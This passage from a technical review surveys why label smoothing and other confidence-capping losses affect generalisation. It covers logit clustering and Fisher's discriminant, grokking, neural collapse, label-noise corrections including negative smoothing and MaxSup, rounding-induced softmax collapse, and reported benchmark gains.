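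All three noise values happen to be positive, so the noise looks informative. Under ordinary cross-entropy, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction, here (0.8, 0.4), which gives logits in the proportions 1, 1.2 and 2. This classifier gets a new example wrong whenever its noise value is below −2. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the classifier gets 16% of new examples wrong, and changing the temperature does not affect this error rate.

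With two classes, label smoothing with ε = 0.1 has a target logit of 2.94. The weights (2.94, 0) put all three training examples exactly on the target, and no other weights do. The resulting classifier gives no weight to the noise in the second coordinate and classifies every new example correctly. Any weight on that coordinate would spread the logits out and increase the loss, because a capped loss rises on both sides of its target.

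Beck and colleagues develop this idea into a general theory of linear classifiers. They consider losses of the form

ℓ(z) = (1 − α) log(1 + exp(−z)) + α f(z),

where f is a convex penalty that treats z and −z alike, and α sets its strength. Label smoothing corresponds to f(z) = ½ log(2 + 2 cosh z) with α = ε, but most of their experiments use the simpler f(z) = z². The loss has its minimum at a finite logit z*, which for the squared penalty is 4.66 at α = 0.001, 2.81 at α = 0.01 and 0.67 at α = 0.2.

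The average loss reaches its theoretical minimum only if every training logit equals z*. A linear classifier usually can't achieve this when there are more examples than input dimensions. Training then finds the weights that bring the logits as close to z* as possible, an effect Beck and colleagues call logit clustering. The finite target exists for any model, but their results on which weights produce the tightest cluster apply only to linear classifiers.

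### Fisher's discriminant

Write m for the mean of the logits over the examples and s for their standard deviation. Doubling the length of the weights doubles both, so the ratio r = s/m depends only on the direction. If the loss is quadratic, (z − z*)², its average is s² + (m − z*)². For a given direction, the best length makes the mean z*/(1 + r²), slightly short of the target, and leaves an average loss of

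z*² r² / (1 + r²).

This increases with r for any target, so the best direction is the one with the smallest ratio of spread to mean. Moving the target from 3 to 6 doubles the best weights and quadruples the loss in every direction, but does not change the ranking of the directions.

The winning direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936. It is Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the mean of the flipped inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated Gaussian features both have a mean of 1, but the first has variance 1 and the second has variance 4. Fisher's discriminant gives the second feature a quarter of the weight of the first, and its error rate is 13.2%, compared with 18.6% for equal weights.

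Beck and colleagues prove that the weights take this direction in two cases. The first is a quadratic loss with any data, provided the number of input dimensions d is smaller than the number of training examples N. In this case, μ and Σ are measured on the training set. The second is Gaussian data with any convex loss that has a single finite minimum. The logits are then Gaussian too, so their mean and spread determine the average loss. At a fixed mean, more spread never lowers the average of a convex function, which again favours the smallest r.

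The Gaussian theorem assumes unlimited data, and in that case capped losses and ordinary cross-entropy lead to the same direction. Because the Gaussian classes overlap, cross-entropy also has a finite minimum, so the same argument applies to it. The two losses differ when the training set is small enough for some weights to separate it perfectly. Cross-entropy then increases the margin indefinitely, while the capped loss keeps tightening the cluster.

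### Why the strength of the penalty matters little

Almost any smooth loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum. So if the logits cluster near the target z*, the direction of the weights should be close to Fisher's, whichever penalty set the target. The penalty's form and strength mainly determine where the target lies, and so how long the weight vector is. Since accuracy depends only on the direction, neither should affect it much.

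Beck and colleagues tested this with 1,500 examples in 1,000 dimensions, using noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The direction of the weights changed abruptly between no penalty and a weak one, then stayed almost constant as α increased. This plateau was flatter when the noise was closer to Gaussian. The length of the weights varied strongly with α throughout.

The approximation can fail on small or irregular datasets. With three training points, adding a sharp penalty on negative logits to a quadratic loss noticeably changed the best direction, because neither theorem applies in that case. In small Gaussian samples, the direction also shifted at very low α. The results describe the end of training, which can take a very long time to reach when the penalty is weak.

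For a linear classifier, the squared-logit penalty is closely related to weight decay. Averaged over the training set, it equals α wᵀMw, where M is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. Weight decay penalises weight equally in every direction. The logit penalty is larger in directions where the data vary more, so doubling the scale of a direction quadruples the penalty per unit of squared weight. In the three-example problem, weight decay always leaves some weight on the noise coordinate. The noise values are positive on average, so a small weight there lowers the cross-entropy while adding almost nothing to the weight-decay penalty.

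### A clean signal in many noisy dimensions

Beck and colleagues extend the example to many dimensions to measure the effect on accuracy. One direction carries the signal, with mean +1 or −1 depending on the class and noise of standard deviation σ_f. The other directions contain only noise, of standard deviation σ_n. The results depend heavily on the ratio d/N.

For ordinary cross-entropy with a perfectly clean signal (σ_f = 0), Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024) prove in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* that the learned classifier depends on whether the noise alone can separate the training examples. In the three-example problem, it can when all the noise values share a sign, which has a probability of one in four. In high dimensions, the probability of separation jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as d/N passes 1/2.

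Below 1/2, the noise weights plateau while the signal weight keeps growing, so the weight vector's direction approaches the signal and accuracy approaches 100%. Above 1/2, both grow in a fixed proportion, and accuracy settles at Φ(1/(σ_n M)), where M is the margin obtained from the noise alone and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In the small example, M is 0.5 and σ_n is 2, which gives the 84% accuracy found above.

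With any convex logit penalty, the limit on d/N for perfect accuracy rises from 1/2 to 1. Weights that use only the signal put every training logit exactly on z*, which gives the lowest possible loss. If d is smaller than N, no other weights do this, so training must end there and accuracy is perfect. If d is larger than N, many other weights do it too, and training ends at weights that also use the noise. For a given number of dimensions, the penalty therefore halves the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy. A classifier trained with weight decay of one fixed strength did not reach 100% accuracy throughout this range.

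### Delayed generalisation

Between the two limits, a weak penalty produces grokking, in which a model fits its training set early but performs well on new data only much later. Beck and colleagues trained classifiers for 200,000 epochs on 2,000 examples in 1,400 dimensions, where the signal was faint but clean. Without a penalty, the classifier overfitted and never recovered. Adding one eventually raised test accuracy, after a delay that grew without limit as α approached zero.

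The delay arises because a weak penalty hardly affects the gradient at first. While the logits are far below z*, training proceeds much as under ordinary cross-entropy, and the classifier builds up weight on the noise. As the logits reach the target, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks and the penalty starts to even out the logits, which gradually removes the noise from the weights. The test loss rises during the first phase and falls during the second, so an engineer who stopped training when the held-out loss began to rise would miss the improvement. The same pattern appeared in a ten-class experiment with α = 0.04.

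Grokking doesn't require a penalty. Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai found it with plain cross-entropy when d/N was just below 1/2. The noise then almost separates the training examples, so the weights on the noise grow very large before they level off. In both cases, training stays for a long time near a solution that overfits before it reaches the one that generalises.

### Where the penalty hurts

A capped classifier's final accuracy does not depend on σ_n, the size of the noise outside the signal direction, as long as d is smaller than N. If that noise doubles, halving the weights on it leaves every logit unchanged, on both training and new data. The loss depends only on the logits, so the best classifier's weights on the noise are halved.

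The maximum-margin classifier also depends on the length of the weights. Larger noise gives a larger logit for the same length, so the classifier relies on the noise more. Doubling all the noise in the three-example problem turns the maximum-margin direction from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5) and raises its error rate from 16% to 40%. The invariance argument requires only a finite minimum, so it also covers ordinary cross-entropy whenever no weights separate the training set.

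The constant accuracy of the capped classifier can still be low. If the signal itself is noisy, training looks for combinations of the other directions that happen to cancel the signal's noise on the training examples. The training logits end up more tightly clustered than the signal alone would allow, and the test logits less so. With Gaussian noise, a quadratic loss and large d and N, the accuracy of Fisher's discriminant estimated from the training set is

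Φ( √(1 − d/N) / (σ_f √(1 + σ_f² d/N)) ).

σ_n does not appear in it, and accuracy approaches 100% as σ_f approaches zero, in agreement with both theorems. At σ_f = 0.5, however, accuracy falls from 97% when d/N is 0.1 to 84% at 0.7 and 72% at 0.9. A classifier that used only the signal direction would score 98% throughout. The move of the limit to d/N = 1 therefore depends on an almost noiseless signal.

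Beck and colleagues used simulations to map where the penalty helps. At d/N = 0.7, the unpenalised classifier's accuracy falls towards 50% as the surrounding noise σ_n grows, so the penalty helps once σ_n is large enough. When σ_n is small, the unpenalised classifier does better. At d/N = 0.4, the unpenalised classifier's accuracy levels off well above 50%, which changes the shape of the region where the penalty helps.

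The theory also assumes that the direction with the least variation is the one worth learning. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, study data for which this is false, such as photographs where each kind of object always appears against the same background. They prove that a linear two-class model trained with label smoothing puts almost all its weight on the feature that varies least within a class. One would expect this from Fisher's formula, which divides by the variance. The perfect generalisation in Beck and colleagues' work has the same cause. In the three-example problem, a model trained with the capped loss relies entirely on the constant first coordinate, whether that coordinate represents the shape of an animal or a watermark on the photograph.

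Chidambaram and Ge changed a single colour value in each training image so that it revealed the class, and left the test images unchanged. Logistic regression with label smoothing had a high test error at every strength they tried, while weight decay gave a much lower one. They then gave each class of MNIST digits its own faint background colour in training and shuffled the colours for testing. A two-layer network showed the same difference, so the effect is not confined to linear models. However, they report the advantage only for weight decay at strengths above zero, so the experiments are better evidence that label smoothing is no substitute for weight decay than that it does worse than plain cross-entropy.

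### A test on real image features

Beck and colleagues checked two of their predictions on features from an 18-layer network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They froze the network, computed 512 features for each CIFAR-10 image and trained only a new linear layer. They used 1,000 training images, so d/N was 0.51, and 9,000 test images.

Adding a squared-logit penalty raised accuracy sharply, and further increases in α then made little difference. Accuracy was below this plateau at small α, and the proposed explanation is that the features are not Gaussian. Each feature vector was then split into a part within the space spanned by the differences between class means and a part perpendicular to that space, and only the perpendicular part was multiplied by various factors. This rescaling made the unpenalised classifier much less accurate, while the penalised classifier's accuracy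 was far more stable.

Both results agree with the theory on data not designed to fit it. But the features came from a network trained without this penalty and could not adapt to it. The penalised layer was also compared with an unpenalised layer rather than with well-tuned weight decay. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain is specific to penalising the logits.

### When the network learns its features

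A deep network can change how spread out its features are. Late in training, the features of all examples in a class often converge to a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. The weights of the final layer line up with these points. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse. It resembles the multi-class version of logit clustering, in which the target logits of the K classes form the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four).

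*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross and colleagues, 2024) measured the pattern in 18-layer and 50-layer networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks trained for 800 epochs with weight decay and without data augmentation. With ε = 0.05, label smoothing gave a lower test error than cross-entropy on the CIFAR datasets and brought the networks closer to collapse, and sooner. When features were equally tight within each class under both losses, the smoothed networks' features were more evenly arranged between classes. That fits the label-smoothing loss, which is lowest when all the wrong classes have equal logits.

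They suggest that the even arrangement improves generalisation, whereas very tight classes may be a sign of overfitting. The measurements show that the arrangement and the lower error occur together, but not that one causes the other.

Their proofs use the unconstrained feature model, which treats every training example's features as free numbers that training can set directly. The usual justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any features. In this model they find the exact optimum when penalties of strength λ_W and λ_H apply to the squared weights and features. The gap between the right logit and each wrong one is

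log(K(1 − c)/c + 1), where c = ε + √(KN λ_W λ_H),

as long as c is below 1. Without the penalties, c equals ε and the formula gives the ordinary target gap for label smoothing. Weight decay simply adds to ε. For ten classes, 50,000 examples and both penalties at 0.0001, c is 0.07 under ordinary cross-entropy, so the best gap is the same as for label smoothing with ε = 0.07 and no decay.

This differs from the linear theory, where the features are fixed and weight decay and a logit penalty lead to different boundaries because they treat noise that the classifier cannot remove differently. When the features are free, none of that noise remains at the optimum, and both losses produce the same arrangement at different scales. The exact solution therefore gives no reason to expect label smoothing to be more accurate.

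Zhou, You and colleagues had already reached this conclusion in *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) for a wider family of losses that includes focal loss. In their experiments, large networks trained to convergence had nearly the same test accuracy with every loss. They attribute the differences that other researchers report to networks that are too small, or training that is too short, to reach the optimum. Guo, Ross and colleagues partially explain why the choice of loss would matter before the optimum is reached. They prove that, near the optimum of the same model, the loss surface is more evenly curved under label smoothing, which usually lets gradient descent converge faster. The proof varies either the weights or the features while holding the other fixed. They also report lower test errors with label smoothing after 800 epochs, which are harder to reconcile with the claim that all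 losses end up equal.

Tight feature clusters on the training data may not be what makes a network generalise. A network could map every training image to the right cluster and still send new images to the wrong ones. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, a standard setting for grokking. The features began to cluster while the model was still only memorising its training examples. They also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that discouraged clustering, and the penalty did not reduce test accuracy. This weakens any explanation in which label smoothing helps simply because it tightens the clusters, although the experiment did not test label smoothing.

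Theorists have begun to replace the free features with ones that a network computes from its inputs. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) analyses a very wide two-layer network with a linear layer on top. Extending the results on Fisher's discriminant in the same way remains an open problem. Beck and colleagues say the main challenge for their theory is training the features and the classifier together.

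Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, analyses label smoothing as an information bottleneck, which keeps what a model's output reveals about the label and discards whatever else it reveals about the input. Kudo treats the output as a class drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. If the model is flexible enough to fit any training set and identical inputs never have different labels, label smoothing gives an optimal trade-off between keeping information about the label and compressing the input, and varying ε from 0 to 1 covers every useful level of compression. With ten equally common classes, the output carries 2.30 nats of information about the label under cross-entropy and 1.80 with ε = 0.1. In both cases it carries no other information about the input.

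The proof concerns only the output for the training examples, and Kudo notes that a network could meet this condition while its inner layers keep much irrelevant detail. To test this, Kudo pasted random handwritten digits over CIFAR-10 photographs, trained networks to classify the photographs, and then trained a second model to read the digits from the last hidden layer. Label smoothing made the digits much harder to recover, so it changed the features. Accuracy on the photographs did not improve significantly, though Kudo had kept training settings that suited the unsmoothed network. In another test, small fragments of a handwritten digit surrounded the complete digit. Heat maps indicated that the smoothed network responded mainly to the complete digit while the ordinary one also responded to the fragments, but their accuracies were nearly equal, at 98.05% and 97.99%.

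## Other explanations: label noise and the size of gradients

Logit clustering explains how a capped loss can help a linear classifier when all the labels are correct. Real datasets often contain wrong labels, and several researchers have asked whether label smoothing limits the damage from these labels. Such a benefit would be puzzling, because label smoothing is mathematically equivalent to adding more wrong labels.

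### Smoothing as added noise

Suppose that each time training uses an example, it keeps the label y with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws a label at random from all K classes. The expected cross-entropy is

(1 − ε)(−log p_y) + ε · (1/K) Σ_k (−log p_k).

Collecting the terms for each class gives an expected loss of −Σ_k q′_k log p_k, where q′ is the smoothed target. This is exactly the label-smoothing loss. The equivalence requires redrawing the label each time the example is used. Randomising the labels only once, before training, gives each example a single fixed label, which a large network can memorise even if it is wrong.

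Smoothing adds to any noise already in the data. If a share ν of the labels is random, smoothing the whole set with strength ε has the same average effect as smoothing clean labels with strength 1 − (1 − ν)(1 − ε). With ten classes and ν = 0.2, the true class has an average target of 0.82 before smoothing and 0.75 after smoothing with ε = 0.1.

Backward correction, a standard remedy for noisy labels, moves the targets in the opposite direction from label smoothing. For ν = 0.2, it gives the observed label a target of 1.225 and every other class −0.025, so that the average target for the true class is exactly 1 again. This is label smoothing with ε = −0.25, so the positive ε of ordinary label smoothing has the wrong sign for undoing the noise.

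Mixing in a uniform distribution narrows the differences between class probabilities but leaves the most likely class the same. The noise and the smoothing can therefore affect accuracy only when the data or the model's flexibility is limited.

### Tests with wrong labels

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones and left the test labels unchanged. They trained networks with 32 and 56 layers on the two CIFAR datasets, five times each, and compared label smoothing with backward correction and forward correction. Forward correction mixes the model's probabilities with the uniform distribution before comparing them with the label, which caps the loss from a badly fitted label. The table gives the mean test accuracy with each method at a strength of 0.1.

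| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 32 layers | 57.06% | 60.70% | 61.29% | 53.91% |
| CIFAR-100, 56 layers | 54.93% | 59.04% | 60.00% | 52.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 80.44% | 83.95% | 80.78% | 77.23% |
| CIFAR-10, 56 layers | 77.98% | 80.98% | 79.66% | 77.32% |

Label smoothing improved every network by three to four percentage points, while backward correction made every network worse despite having the better theoretical justification. In further tests with the 32-layer network, backward correction beat cross-entropy only at high strengths, and label smoothing also worked best at strengths well above the true noise rate. On ImageNet, smoothing raised the accuracy of a 50-layer network from 70.86% to 71.55% at ε = 0.2 but lowered it to 70.59% at ε = 0.6, while forward correction raised it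 to 73.35%.

For the 32-layer network on CIFAR-100, Lukasik and colleagues also examined the training images with wrong labels. Without smoothing, the network predicted their wrong label for 17.9% of them and the true class for 39.9%. At ε = 0.2, these figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training images rose much less, from 86.8% to 88.3%. Smoothing therefore changed many of the predicted classes, as well as lowering the network's confidence in wrong labels.

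### Shrinkage and symmetric losses

Lukasik and colleagues explain these results as shrinkage, meaning that smoothing pulls the weights towards zero, as weight decay does. They prove that the penalty smoothing adds to a linear classifier's loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. They also trained a linear classifier on two compact clusters of points after flipping 5% of the labels in one cluster. The flipped labels drew the boundary towards that cluster, and either label smoothing or weight decay moved it back.

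But shrinkage alone cannot improve accuracy. In Lukasik and colleagues' simplest example, a linear model trained with squared error on centred data, smoothing multiplies every weight by 1 − ε and changes no predicted class. To improve accuracy, smoothing must also turn the decision boundary, as it did in the two-cluster example, but the theorem does not show that it will. The noise in the two-cluster example also affected only one class, whereas the noise in the CIFAR tests affected all classes equally. Lukasik and colleagues leave open the formal link between smoothing and shrinkage.

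Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021), in *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise*, give a mathematical reason why small logits should make a classifier more tolerant of noise. Their argument uses symmetric losses. A loss is symmetric if its values for the K possible labels always add up to the same constant S, whatever the prediction. Suppose a share ρ of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. If the loss for the true class is ℓ, the expected loss is

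(1 − ρ)ℓ + ρ(S − ℓ)/(K − 1) = (1 − ρK/(K − 1))ℓ + ρS/(K − 1).

The noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same classifier minimises it as long as ρ is below (K − 1)/K.

Cross-entropy is not symmetric, but when the logits are close to zero it is approximately log K − (z_y − z̄), where z̄ is the mean logit. The differences z_y − z̄ add up to zero over all the labels, so this approximation is symmetric. A strong penalty on the outputs keeps the logits close to zero. If the penalty is quadratic, replacing 20% of the labels at random shrinks the optimal logits to 80% of their clean values and leaves every predicted class unchanged.

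The theorem covers the limit where the penalty's weight goes to infinity, and the approximation is poor at ordinary strengths. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the best prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.09, but the approximation gives −1.76. For deep networks, the result applies only to solutions whose outputs are close to zero. Applying it to label smoothing and the confidence penalty also requires a step that Shoham and colleagues only sketch. Heavy smoothing worked well on CIFAR but did harm on ImageNet, and the theory fits the CIFAR results better.

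### Negative smoothing

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, allowed ε to be negative. Let ε* be the best amount of smoothing for clean labels. If a share ν of the labels is already random, the total smoothing equals ε* when

ε = (ε* − ν)/(1 − ν).

With ε* = 0.1, the formula gives 0.05 for ν = 0.05, but −0.125 for ν = 0.2 and −0.8 for ν = 0.5. When ν exceeds ε*, the noise has already smoothed the labels too much, so the training targets should be sharper than one-hot labels.

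Negative smoothing encourages confidence instead of capping it. The smoothed loss is cross-entropy plus ε(z_y − z̄), so with a negative ε, the loss for a single example falls towards minus infinity as the gap between z_y and z̄ widens. The formula can work only when similar inputs have different labels, so that widening the gap for one narrows it for another. Wei and colleagues tested it on Waveform, a small two-class dataset, with 10% of the labels flipped. The average loss was 0.198 at the recommended ε of −0.25, close to the 0.180 they measured with clean labels and no smoothing. It fell to −61,893 at ε = −1.5.

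They then trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR images with various shares of wrong labels. For the noisy data, they trained both from scratch and from a network already trained with cross-entropy, and reported the better result. The table shows the best test accuracy among three positive and six negative values of ε.

| Data | Wrong labels | No smoothing | Best positive ε | Best negative ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
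| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 91.44% | 93.05% | 93.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 85.08% | 88.88% | 88.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 80.42% | 82.11% | 84.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 75.34% | 74.21% | 77.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 48.03% | 54.26% | 58.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 38.11% | 41.57% | 46.46% |

Negative smoothing clearly did better at high noise, although choosing the best of six values rather than three gives it some advantage. The formula does not predict the details. With 20% of labels wrong, it recommends an ε of about −0.3 if clean labels need no smoothing, but the highest accuracies came at −6 and −4, and 0.8, at the other end of the range, did almost as well. When the wrong labels followed a fixed pattern instead of being spread evenly, positive smoothing did better at 20% noise, with 90.49% accuracy compared with 89.70% for negative smoothing. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with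 real labelling errors, negative smoothing reached 74.24% and positive smoothing 73.44%.

Backward correction is also a form of negative smoothing, and it did badly in Lukasik and colleagues' tests unless the correction was strong. The starting point may explain part of the difference. Wei and colleagues note that networks learn correctly labelled examples first, so sharpening the predictions after a period of ordinary training mostly reinforces correct patterns. Methods designed for wrong labels can do much better than either kind of smoothing. With 40% noise on CIFAR-100, a method that discourages the network from abandoning its early predictions reached 68.03% accuracy.

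### The pull of a mislabelled example

Limiting confidence may also regularise by changing the size of each example's gradient. Under cross-entropy, training keeps raising the logits of easy examples, while a mislabelled example produces a large gradient until the network fits it. A cap should stop the easy examples at a finite confidence and limit how closely the network fits the wrong labels.

Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", and a ten-class network gives cat a probability of 0.90, dog 0.02 and each other class 0.01. The table shows the push on the dog logit at this point and later, if training raises the probability of dog to 0.95.

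| Loss | Push when dog has 0.02 | Push when dog has 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.89 | −0.04 |
| Negative smoothing, ε = −0.25 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| Baikal | 4.98 | −0.84 |
| Forward correction, ν = 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

A finite target does not in itself protect a network from a wrong label. Label smoothing weakens the initial pull towards the wrong label by only 9%, and reverses it only above a probability of 0.91, when the network already predicts "dog". Baikal has a much lower target confidence, but at first it pulls five times as hard as cross-entropy. Forward correction more than halves the pull without capping confidence, which may be why it did better than smoothing on noisy ImageNet.

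The cap may still help through the correctly labelled examples nearby. Suppose that fitting the wrong label narrows the logit gap of a correctly labelled cat photograph by 1. If cross-entropy had raised that photograph's confidence to 0.999, it falls to 0.997, and the gradient that widens the gap again is only 0.003. If label smoothing had held the confidence at 0.91, it falls to 0.79 and the gradient is 0.12, about 45 times as large. Under a capped loss, easy examples therefore stop raising confidence once it reaches the cap, but their gradients counteract changes to their logits. This could explain why smoothing halved the share of wrong labels that the CIFAR-100 network fitted, but Lukasik and colleagues measured predictions there, not gradients.

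### Penalising the largest logit

Zhou and colleagues are concerned with the case in which the label is right and the network is wrong. Label smoothing still penalises the labelled logit then, which slightly weakens the correction. Their alternative, MaxSup, penalises the largest logit instead:

cross-entropy + ε(z_max − z̄).

On a correctly classified example, the labelled class has the largest logit, so MaxSup and label smoothing are identical. On a misclassified example, MaxSup equals label smoothing plus ε(z_max − z_y), which penalises the amount by which the wrong class's logit exceeds the labelled one. If the photograph in the previous example really shows a dog, MaxSup pushes the dog logit up with a gradient of size 0.99, compared with 0.89 for label smoothing and 0.98 for cross-entropy.

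Zhou and colleagues trained DeiT-Small, a small image transformer, on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 74.21% with cross-entropy, 75.91% with label smoothing and 76.12% with MaxSup. They report that MaxSup beat label smoothing by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points across their ImageNet experiments. The difference between the two methods was larger when they trained a new linear layer to classify CIFAR-10 images using features from a 50-layer ImageNet network. Accuracy was 81.4% with features from ordinary training, 74.6% with label smoothing and 81.0% with MaxSup. Label smoothing also made the features within each class more alike than MaxSup did.

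To show that label smoothing's penalty on misclassified examples does harm, the MaxSup paper trained DeiT-Small with only that penalty added to cross-entropy, and accuracy fell to 73.63%. However, it divided the penalty by the number of logits above the labelled class's logit, whereas label smoothing divides it by all 1,000 classes. When only one wrong logit is higher, this makes the penalty 1,000 times as strong as in label smoothing. The test therefore shows harm only from a much stronger penalty. Removing the penalty at roughly its normal strength raised accuracy by only 0.07 points, so most of MaxSup's advantage probably comes from its extra push against the leading wrong class.

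That extra push becomes a drawback when the label is wrong, because the loss can't distinguish a wrong label from a wrong prediction. If the photograph labelled "dog" shows a cat, MaxSup penalises the cat logit, which is rightly the largest, and pushes the model towards "dog" slightly harder than cross-entropy does.

### When rounding stops learning

Plain cross-entropy can also fail on clean labels for a numerical reason. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on tasks such as finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 113. A network trained without regularisation on 40% of all pairs learned those pairs but did no better than chance on the rest.

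Once the network fitted all its training pairs, its weight updates mostly scaled up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues call this naive loss minimisation. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and the scaling direction reached 0.9, where 1 means the directions are identical.

This growth eventually causes rounding errors in the softmax. Software usually subtracts the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials, so the denominator is 1 plus the remaining exponentials. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than 0.0000001 to 1 leaves exactly 1. So when the correct logit is far enough ahead, the calculated probability is 1, and both the loss and the gradient on that logit are zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

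*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) expresses the threshold as a margin, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. Collapse begins at a margin of about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bfloat16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Several interventions support this explanation. Prieto and colleagues found that test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, and that collapse began later in 64-bit arithmetic. They then replaced the softmax with StableMax, which uses x + 1 in place of exp(x) for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With this change, the same networks generalised without regularisation. Removing the part of each gradient that points along the weights had the same effect, and one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. Label smoothing prevented collapse but allowed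 only partial generalisation, which Prieto and colleagues attribute to a bias that smoothing introduces.

Barron and colleagues show that the collapse is caused by a fault in the software, not in cross-entropy. The gradient on the correct logit is p − 1, which the computer evaluates as zero once p has rounded to 1. Calculating the gradient as minus the sum of the other classes' probabilities avoids this error. On one arithmetic task without weight decay, test accuracy with the standard calculation fell from 61% to 23% when the margin reached 16.6, while accuracy with the corrected calculation reached 85%.

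The fall coincided with a spike in the training loss. The Adam optimiser divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. After a period of near-zero gradients this average is tiny, so the first larger gradient causes a huge step. Rounding can therefore make the training loss jump, even though the loss function has no cap.

These margins are much larger than those of most image classifiers, and Barron and colleagues describe them as uncommon in standard large-scale training. Label smoothing with ten classes and ε = 0.1 has a target margin of 2.3. Even after 4,000 epochs without regularisation, the image network trained by Soudry and colleagues had a typical margin of about 10. Prieto and colleagues found that StableMax lowered an 18-layer network's ImageNet accuracy from 69.33% to 65.87%. Preventing collapse is therefore unlikely to explain much of label smoothing's benefit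 on ordinary images.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations can all be partly right, but they predict different results when one condition changes.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Correcting the average label | The best ε falls as labels become noisier, and eventually turns negative |
| Near-symmetric loss at small logits | Stronger smoothing makes predictions less sensitive to evenly spread noise |
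| Shrinkage of the weights | Weight decay can replace label smoothing |
| Resistance from easy examples | Two losses with the same target confidence protect differently against wrong labels if one is steeper around the target |
| Weak correction of mistakes | MaxSup's advantage depends on misclassified training examples, and shrinks or reverses when many labels are wrong |
| Rounding errors | The benefit of a cap disappears with more precise arithmetic |
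| Logit clustering | A linear classifier can improve even with clean labels and no training errors, and the strength of the cap matters little |

The evidence is clearest against shrinkage as a complete explanation. Chidambaram and Ge found that label smoothing made classifiers rely on a misleading feature but weight decay did not, so the two are not interchangeable. The evidence on the best ε is mixed. Lukasik and colleagues found that heavy positive smoothing worked well at 20% label noise, while Wei and colleagues found that negative smoothing worked better at higher noise.

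Label noise also explains little when the labels are correct. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derives the best amount of smoothing for noisy labels but leaves open whether smoothing can help without noise.

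## How much accuracy improves, on the training task and on others

On standard image tasks with clean labels, limiting confidence usually raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. Other changes to training matter far more. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), adding augmentation, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) raised an ImageNet network's test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%, while its training accuracy fell from 99.53% to 92.18%.

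Regularisers typically lower training accuracy and raise test accuracy. If capped losses improve accuracy in the same way, they should help more on small datasets, where overfitting is worse, and less when combined with other regularisers that already reduce it.

### The tests of 2017

Pereyra and colleagues compared label smoothing and the confidence penalty on images, text and speech. Their models are now obsolete, but the results show how much the benefit depends on the baseline. Lower scores are better in every row except those for translation.

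| Task | Measure | Baseline | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Test error | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | Test error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |
| Penn Treebank (English text) | Perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| TIMIT (speech) | Phoneme error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |
| English to German, no dropout | BLEU | 21.24 | 22.42 | 22.52 |
| English to German, with dropout | BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |

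Every baseline except the first translation baseline used dropout. The two methods replaced dropout on MNIST and were added to it in the other tests that used it.

The gains on images were small. On MNIST, the confidence penalty reduced mistakes on 10,000 test digits from about 128 with dropout to 117, with an uncertainty of about 6 on each figure. The dropout network also had a learning rate 50 times lower, so the two networks differed in more than the regulariser. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced mistakes by 27 in 10,000, but there is no measure of variation between runs. With data augmentation, neither the penalty nor dropout improved accuracy.

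Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per word, so the improvement on Penn Treebank means the loss fell from 4.36 to 4.31. The model may have become less overconfident without getting better at picking the next word. The baseline was also a score other researchers had published in 2014, whereas Pereyra and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and used the best.

The clearest gain was on TIMIT, which has only 3,512 training utterances. Label smoothing cut the error rate in recognising individual speech sounds (phonemes) by 1.6 percentage points, well beyond the variation across five runs.

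The translation system was trained on 5 million sentence pairs. Without dropout, label smoothing and the confidence penalty each raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, by just over one point. Dropout alone raised it by more than two. When added to dropout, label smoothing raised the score by only 0.11 points and the confidence penalty didn't raise it at all, so most of their benefit overlapped with that of dropout.

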